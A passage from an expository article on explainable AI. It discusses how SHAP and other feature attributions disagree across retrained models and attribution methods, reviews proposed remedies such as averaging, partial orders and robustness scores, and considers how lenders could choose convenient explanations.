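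Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. If a pair's less common order appears in 10% of models, they put the chance of detecting it at 32% in most places in the paper and at about 60% in others. But their test can also count too many datasets as unstable. They calculate that a pair whose less common order appears in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would cross it about 90% of the time. Datasets with more features have more pairs, which may partly explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others.

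In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 XGBoost models the lender used for 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. Five of the eight features were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. The most common conflict was between salary and bonus, which would matter little if the rejection notice gave income as the reason.

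Explanations can differ even more between kinds of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP attributions from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases for which all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both XGBoost and the regression classified as high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions in XGBoost's attributions and age in the regression's.

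Some of the gap between the trees and the regression may come from the attribution methods, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression. With LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. The reason for the drop is uncertain, because LIME fits a linear model to every prediction, which could also make different models look more alike.

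The paper's central experiment is also weaker than it looks. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and the regression. The paper concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap. But Caraker and colleagues found that changing the seed doesn't change XGBoost's rankings unless the model samples rows or columns during training. If the experiment used the default settings, like the rest of the study, the two XGBoost models were probably identical. Neural networks trained on the same data had a mean correlation of 0.552, not much higher than the 0.509 between neural networks and trees. The kind of model clearly matters, but it isn't the only cause of the disagreement.

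The attribution method also affects how stable a model appears to be. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, a second stage of training. They measured overlap by dividing the area that both heatmaps highlighted by the area that either did, and averaged this over 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages:

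| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 looks the most stable with Grad-CAM++. The paper calls this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. The experiment compares two stages of one network's training rather than separate models, but it gives a bank reason not to assume that another method would show the same variation as SHAP.

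### Why one ranking cannot match every model

Caraker and colleagues argue that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more. It is stable if it stays the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (This is different from the completeness of Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to a total.) The proof is short:

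1. Take two accurate models, one that relies more on debt than on repayments and one that relies more on repayments than on debt.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it is debt.
3. A stable ranking must also put debt first for the model that relies more on repayments.
4. A ranking that is faithful to that model must put repayments first, which is a contradiction.

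The same argument works if the ranking starts with repayments. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms the reasoning, but not that real models meet the condition in the first step. The result depends almost entirely on that condition, since a single fixed ranking can't match two models that rank the features in opposite orders.

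They show that such models exist if two features play exactly the same role in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Each order is then equally likely, so any fixed order contradicts half of the models. However, correlated features are not always interchangeable. On data from the lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. A faithful, stable and complete ranking of those pairs is possible, so the paper's main claim about all correlated features is too broad.

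The theorem also matters more for some purposes than for others. A scientist who wants to know which facts predict default should worry if the answer changes with the random seed. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, and a ranking can be faithful to that model and complete, though it might change when the model is retrained.

### Averaging over retrained models

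The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, DASH, gives up completeness. The bank trains $M$ models with different seeds, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over them, and reports a tie between features that it can't reliably separate. For features $j$ and $k$, the test is

$$Z_{jk}=\frac{|\bar\varphi_j-\bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt M}$$

where $\bar\varphi_j$ is the average importance of feature $j$ and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between the two features' importance. The bank reports a tie if $Z_{jk}$ is below 1.96.

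In simulations with groups of correlated features, pairs of features within a group changed order 16% to 19% of the time with single models and 3% to 4% of the time with averages over 25 models. Bootstrap SHAP, which addresses noise in estimating one model's scores, did not improve on single models.

Averaging alone doesn't produce ties. If debt and repayments have the same expected importance, each will have the higher average in about half of the separate sets of models. Caraker and colleagues prove that the averages are equal for balanced sets, in which each feature dominates in the same number of models. With two features, a set of 25 models cannot be balanced because 25 is odd, so the tie has to come from the test.

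The test measures how precisely the bank knows the average, not how much the models conflict, so training more models can break a tie without making them agree more. Suppose debt's importance exceeds that of repayments by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across models. With 25 models, $Z$ is 1.0 and the bank reports a tie. With 400 models, $Z$ is 4.0 and it ranks debt first. In both cases, if the differences are normally distributed, only 58% of the individual models rely more on debt.

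The same thing can happen with real data. In the breast cancer dataset, 48% of the models contradicted the majority on the order of two size measurements. Caraker and colleagues estimate that averages over about 120 models would order the pair consistently 95% of the time. A reader of the averaged ranking might think the order was certain, although many of the models contradict it. If the bank wants a tie to warn readers that models conflict, it should base the tie on the share of models that agree.

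An average over models may also describe none of them. In the earlier example, averaging models A and B gives debt and repayments an importance of 0.10 each. This is a fair summary of what equally accurate models could use. But if model A made the decision and the bank's record of repayments contains an error, correcting the error would change nothing for the applicant. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction. When someone needs to understand a particular model, they suggest reporting its SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability. DASH also averages absolute values, so it cannot show that models disagree about whether a feature helped or hurt.

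### Merging without hiding the conflict

The simplest addition to an average attribution is a range. A bank could report income's attribution as 0.20, with a range of −0.10 to 0.50, so the officer would see that the methods disagree about its sign. This range is not a confidence interval, because its width depends on which methods the bank ran, and adding a method can never narrow it.

The bank can also use intervals to decide which features to rank. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, one approach left two features unordered when the confidence intervals for their SHAP values overlapped. It ordered only about 55% of pairs, and those pairs changed places only 0.2% to 3.1% of the time. The average over 25 models ordered every pair, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable.

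A partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unordered, makes this choice explicit. *Partial Order in Chaos* proposes keeping only the orderings that all good models share. A bank could apply the same rule to attribution methods. When M1, M2 and M3 rank the loan features by magnitude, they do not agree on the order of a single pair, so nothing is left to report. When they rank by signed score, all three put income and account age above debt and late payments. The bank would then report two groups, with no order inside either:

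- more favourable: income, account age
- less favourable: debt, late payments

The partial order gives much less information than the full rankings that voting rules produce, often after breaking cycles and ties, but every ordering in it has unanimous support. It still doesn't show that M3 gives income a negative score. The bank could also apply the unanimity rule to signs and report that account age helped, that debt and late payments hurt, and that it is unresolved whether income helped or hurt.

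Requiring unanimity also has a drawback, because one poor method or model can remove an ordering that all the others support. Suppose 95% of good models rank debt above account age. A random sample of 20 of them would all agree on this ranking only 36% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1% of the time. The result therefore depends on how many models the bank examines and how accurate a model must be to be included.

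A bank can use a score to decide when an explanation is reliable enough to report, instead of showing the conflict. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) test such a score on explanations averaged across a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, each with its own attribution method. If one model predicts a different class from the other two, the researchers reverse the signs of its attribution before averaging, so that all three attributions refer to the same class.

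The robustness score comes from their 2024 paper and is based on rank correlations between an explanation and the explanations of slightly altered copies of the input. Here, a copy is used only if all three models' predictions stay the same. If three altered copies of the loan applicant had correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, the score would be their average, 0.73, and a bank with a threshold of 0.7 would report the explanation.

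Vascotto and colleagues again used the AUC, on which chance gives 0.5, to check whether the score is higher when the models predict the same class:

| | Averaged explanation | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.590 | 0.697 (neural network) |
| Bank marketing | 0.610 | 0.626 (random forest) |
| Home equity loans | 0.610 | 0.675 (neural network) |
| Cancer | 0.921 | 0.921 (random forest) |
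| White wine | 0.495 | 0.509 (nearest neighbours) |

The averaged explanation never beat the best single model. Its one good result, on the cancer data, depends on only four test cases in which the models disagreed. The neural network's explanations for white wine had the highest average robustness of the three models, 0.93, but an AUC of 0.05, which means they were almost always more robust when the models disagreed about the class. A user who relied on high robustness scores there would have trusted the wrong explanations.

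Vascotto and colleagues also acknowledge that large scores with opposite signs can still cancel out in their average. Their average combines different models and different attribution methods, so a low robustness score could reflect differences between the models or between the methods.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* checks variation between models more directly. Its reliability score is the average rank correlation between the SHAP attributions of several models that make the same prediction for a case. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with them, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. These figures come from the same datasets used to set the thresholds, so the score may do worse elsewhere. The score can help a bank decide when to warn that another accurate model would give different reasons, but a low score is not evidence that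 the explanation is unfaithful to the bank's own model.

### How people respond to conflict and uncertainty

Whether merging helps also depends on how people use the merged explanation. Krishna and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both studied data scientists, but neither study compared a merged explanation with the separate attributions or with a version that showed the uncertainty.

In their study, seeing a conflict led some participants to answer "it depends", a caution that a merged chart would not have prompted. But most participants struggled to read the scores even without intervals, so adding intervals might confuse more people than it helps. Elangovan and Ting cite warnings in earlier work that inconsistent explanations can mislead doctors, which is a reason to explain any conflict that is shown.

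An experiment could test whether merging attributions removes a useful warning. Researchers would give loan officers the same cases with either three separate attributions, a plain average, or an average with ranges and signs. Some of the models would wrongly count income against applicants. If fewer officers found this fault with the plain average than with the separate attributions, merging would have removed a useful warning. The test should also include sound models, because an officer who investigates every conflict would find all the faults but waste a lot of time.

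### Choosing a convenient explanation

Conflicting explanations also allow a bank to choose one that suits it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) raise this concern about parties whose interests differ from the recipients'. A bank that fears a lawsuit has a motive to deliberately hide a fault that a data scientist choosing by intuition may hide by accident.

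Variation between models widens the choice further. If each retrained model has an even chance of relying more on salary than on bonus, a bank that trains five models has a 97% chance of getting at least one that does. The bank could then use that model, and the model's explanation would be both convenient and faithful.

A fixed merging rule limits the choice of scores, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest scores that go into it. If the bank in the loan example can choose any one method, it could report an income score of −0.10, 0.20 or 0.50. If it has to average at least two of the three methods, the possible scores are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35. If it has to average all three, only 0.20 is possible.

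But none of these averages is negative, so under the rule nobody sees M3's negative attribution for income. A bank could adopt the rule to hide the conflict.

Much of the freedom also moves to the bank's decisions before merging. If each of the three methods allows three baselines, there are 27 sets of attributions to average. The four ways of rescaling that Mahlau and Nolde compared bring the number of possible averages to 108. The bank could also add a near-duplicate of whichever method gives the most convenient scores. Elangovan and Ting point out a similar opportunity with their X-ray networks. A developer could report InceptionV3's overlap of 0.777 with LayerCAM and leave out the 0.643 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting want companies to name the attribution method in their submissions to regulators and to test claims about stability with several methods.

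The bank would have less freedom to shape the result if it had to fix the methods, baselines, merging rule and number of retrained models before seeing any attributions. But it could still favour a combination that had produced convenient results on an earlier model. An auditor would therefore need the separate attributions as well as the merged one, and enough access to the model to try other combinations.
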